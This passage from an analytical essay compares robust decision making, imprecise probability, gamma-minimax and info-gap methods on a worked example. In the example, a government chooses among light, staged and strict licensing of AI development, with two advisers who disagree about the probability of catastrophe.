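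Ratios are probably the best choice, since people who estimate small risks tend to be wrong by a multiple rather than a fixed amount. Someone who estimates a risk at 3 per cent could easily be persuaded that it is 1 or 9 per cent, but hardly that it is negative. However, this reasoning relies on a claim about which errors are likely, and the nested sets are supposed to require no such claims.

### The same decision under RDM

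An RDM analyst doesn't need a central estimate. Suppose the parties agree that u is between 1 and 30 per cent, and the analyst counts the futures in which each policy's regret is at most 3.

| Policy | Passes, with evenly spaced futures | Passes, with logarithmic spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 25% | 62% |
| Staged licensing | 77% | 93% |
| Strict licensing | 92% | 65% |

Even spacing puts as many futures between 20 and 21 per cent as between 1 and 2 per cent, while logarithmic spacing puts as many between 1 and 2 per cent as between 10 and 20 per cent. Strict licensing comes out ahead under even spacing, and staged licensing does under logarithmic spacing. The average value of u is 15.5 per cent with even spacing and 8.5 per cent with logarithmic spacing, and minimising expected loss at those averages would lead to the same two choices. The spacing therefore affects the decision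 as an assumption about probabilities would, which illustrates the objection about hidden probabilities.

The result also depends on the range. With even spacing, staged licensing would win if the parties lowered the top of the range from 30 per cent to below about 26 per cent.

Researchers who use RDM know about this problem. Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2022), in *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*, say the method relies on "scenario neutrality", the idea that how analysts generate futures doesn't affect robustness if the futures are uniformly distributed and cover a wide enough range. They note that several researchers have found cases where this may not hold, and propose recalculating robustness under many other distributions. Reis and Shortridge (2020), in *Impact of Uncertainty Parameter Distribution on Robust Decision Making Outcomes*, tested how the distributions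 affect a choice between water reservoirs. Wider distributions lowered robustness scores and could change which conditions seemed to make a reservoir fail. Reis and Shortridge recommend sampling from wide, uniform distributions.

That advice makes it harder to miss a dangerous future, but here it would favour strict licensing. If the range ran from 0 to 100 per cent, strict licensing would pass in 97 per cent of evenly spaced futures and staged licensing in 23 per cent, mainly because most of those futures would be ones neither adviser believes in.

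The search for failure conditions is more useful to the government in this case than the count, which is the least useful part of an RDM study. The search shows that staged licensing fails only above 23.3 per cent and strict licensing only below 3.3 per cent. The advisers can then discuss which of these conditions is more likely. The optimist's estimate is just below the lower limit and the pessimist's is just below the upper one, so the two would probably still disagree, but about a much narrower question.

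### The same decision under imprecise probability

An analyst using imprecise probability can treat every value of u from 1 to 30 per cent as a possible probability of catastrophe and apply a decision rule to the whole set.

| Policy | Worst expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 30 | 21 |
| Staged licensing | 14 | 5 |
| Strict licensing | 9 | 5.1 |

Gamma-minimax selects strict licensing, which has the lowest worst-case expected loss. Every policy's loss rises with u, so only the highest value in the range affects the choice. The optimist could lower their estimate to one in a million without changing the result. When all the policies' losses rise together, applying gamma-minimax to a set that includes both advisers' estimates amounts to following the pessimist.

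This result agrees with the theorem that Troffaes and Gosling proved about info-gap and gamma-minimax. The lowest worst-case loss is 9. An info-gap user who sets the ceiling at 9 also chooses strict licensing, which keeps the loss within that ceiling up to exactly 30 per cent.

A rule that minimises the largest regret narrowly selects staged licensing. If the top of the range were 31 per cent instead of 30, staged licensing's largest regret would rise to 5.3 and the rule would select strict licensing. Nobody could justify choosing one of those figures over the other, so the government should treat the two policies as tied under this rule.

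Maximality excludes none of the policies, because each is best somewhere in the range. The agreed evidence does not justify excluding any of them. Maximality also shows what further evidence would be useful. If the optimist accepted that u is at least 4 per cent, light rules would drop out, because staged licensing would beat them throughout the remaining range. If the pessimist accepted that u is at most 13 per cent, strict licensing would drop out.

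### Starting from each adviser's estimate

One way to repair info-gap is to run it separately from each party's estimate. Sniedovich recommended something similar in 2007, calling it advisable "if not imperative" to analyse other starting estimates as well. Hayes wrote in a 2011 report, which Sniedovich quotes in *The CSIRO Report (Keith Hayes, 2011)*, that info-gap may not identify a single best course of action if two equally credible experts have different best estimates. Analysts learn this, he wrote, only if they test more than one estimate.

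With the limit of 3 on regret, the two analyses give these results in percentage points:

| Policy | Robustness from the optimist's 3% | Robustness from the pessimist's 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 5.3 | 0 |
| Staged licensing | 20.3 | 3.3 |
| Strict licensing | 0 | 16.7 |

Staged licensing is the only policy with any robustness under both advisers' estimates, so both advisers can accept it. It is the pessimist's second choice, however, and would fail if the pessimist had underestimated the risk by a sixth. Staged licensing remains the only policy acceptable to both whatever scale is used to measure error, because a policy that fails at the estimate itself has zero robustness on every scale.

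The repair works less well when opinions are further apart. If the pessimist's estimate were 30 per cent, staged licensing would fail at that estimate, strict licensing would still fail at 3 per cent, and no policy would be acceptable at both estimates. Each additional party can only shrink the list of policies that everyone accepts, so the government has to decide whose estimates count, or one person with an extreme view could veto every policy.

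### Starting from a set of distributions

Troffaes and Gosling showed that info-gap can use nested sets of probability distributions instead of nested sets of values. This change achieves little by itself in the licensing example. Each expected loss is linear in u, so only the average of a distribution over u matters. An analyst who puts growing sets around a central distribution therefore gets the same answers as one who puts growing intervals around that distribution's average, and the advisers can still dispute the centre.

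The smallest set can contain more than one distribution, because Troffaes and Gosling require only that the sets never lose a member as they grow. Ben-Haim calls the property of starting from one estimate "contraction", and notes that the theorems on robustness and probability don't depend on it. The analyst can therefore start with every weighted mixture of the two advisers' estimates, with averages from 3 to 20 per cent, and expand the set from there.

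With a limit of 3 on regret, strict licensing and light rules each fail somewhere in the smallest set, leaving only staged licensing. With a ceiling of 10 on losses, staged licensing passes with no margin, while strict licensing stays within the ceiling until the average reaches 40 per cent. Both advisers can keep their estimates, and nobody has to choose a weight.

This version agrees with the separate analyses about which policies both advisers can accept and has the same weakness. If the smallest set ran from 1 to 30 per cent, all three policies would exceed the regret limit within it and so have zero robustness. Expanding the set outward also requires a scale of error, although the scale matters less when the smallest set already covers most of the disagreement.

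### Redesigning the policy

The government could also look for a new policy that works over a wider range of u. Staged licensing fails when u is high, so officials might add a clause that tightens the tests automatically after any serious incident. Suppose this costs another half a unit and raises the share of the risk removed from 60 to 70 per cent. The expected loss is then 2.5 + 30u, and the regret stays within 3 for every u up to 32.5 per cent.

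No adviser ranks the new policy first, but accepting it adds only about half a unit to the loss each one expects. At 3 per cent its loss is 3.4, against 3 for light rules, and at 20 per cent it is 8.5, against 8 for strict licensing. The policy passes in every future from 1 to 30 per cent, so the spacing of the futures no longer matters. Its largest regret over that range is 2.5, half that of staged licensing.

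If everyone agrees that u lies between 1 and 30 per cent, the containment proof applies. The new policy is acceptable throughout that range, so it is at least as robust as any of the others for every estimate and scale. Without that agreement, an analyst who starts from 20 per cent and measures error in percentage points still ranks strict licensing first, by 16.7 points to 12.5.

Gamma-minimax also still selects strict licensing, since the new policy's worst expected loss is 11.5. Both advisers can defend the new policy, even though the rules don't all select the same one.

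Adding a policy also changes the regret of the existing ones. Light rules used to pass up to 8.3 per cent and now pass only up to 7.9 per cent, though the rules themselves haven't changed. Mogensen and Thorstad's warning about regret applies here, and the government should recalculate the acceptable ranges whenever it adds an option.

This is the most promising repair because it reduces reliance on the estimate, but it is also the only one that may be impossible. The redesigned policy passes at 30 per cent only if it removes at least 68 per cent of the risk, which leaves little margin if the clause works less well than expected.

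### What one uncertain number leaves out

The example assumes that the effectiveness of each policy is known, but no regulator knows this. Strict licensing might remove only 70 per cent of the risk if some developers moved abroad. Its expected loss would then be 6 + 30u. With a ceiling of 10, it would stay within the limit only for values of u up to 13.3 per cent, instead of 40, and staged licensing would be more robust. If staged licensing works as assumed, strict licensing comes first under that ceiling only if it removes more than 80 per cent of the risk. The advisers no longer have to agree about u, but they still have to agree on whether strict licensing would be that effective.

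The size of the catastrophe is just as uncertain. If the loss were 300 units instead of 100, every threshold for u would fall by two-thirds, and strict licensing would have the lowest expected loss when u is above 4.4 per cent instead of 13.3. An error in the size of the loss has the same effect as an equal proportional error in the probability, and the two can compound. Troffaes and Gosling point out that the cost of an animal disease outbreak depends on how quickly officials confirm the disease and the government responds. The same is probably true of many AI accidents, but none of the three licensing policies includes spending on detection or response.

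Errors may also be correlated. A pessimist who puts u at 20 per cent may also doubt that licensing works. If the pessimist thought strict licensing removed 70 per cent of the risk and staged licensing 40 per cent, the expected losses would be 12 and 14, and no policy would meet the ceiling of 10. Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013), in *Severe uncertainty and info‐gap decision theory*, found that ecologists who use info-gap concentrate on uncertain parameters and typically ignore dependence between them and uncertainty about the model's structure. RDM analysts can make a similar mistake. *The deep uncertainties of designing scenarios to assess vulnerabilities under deep uncertainty*, a study of planning in the Colorado River Basin, warns that treating uncertain factors as uniform and independent can bias which policies look most robust.

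Finally, the government in the example chooses once and never learns anything. If it gives the two advisers equal weight, the average risk is 11.5 per cent and staged licensing is best, with an expected loss of 6.6. If it could find out which adviser was right before choosing, it would pick light rules or strict licensing accordingly, and its expected loss would be 5.5. The information is therefore worth up to 1.1 units, more than twice the cost of the redesign. A policy that is easy to tighten or relax could capture some of that value, but the loss formulas don't count that benefit.
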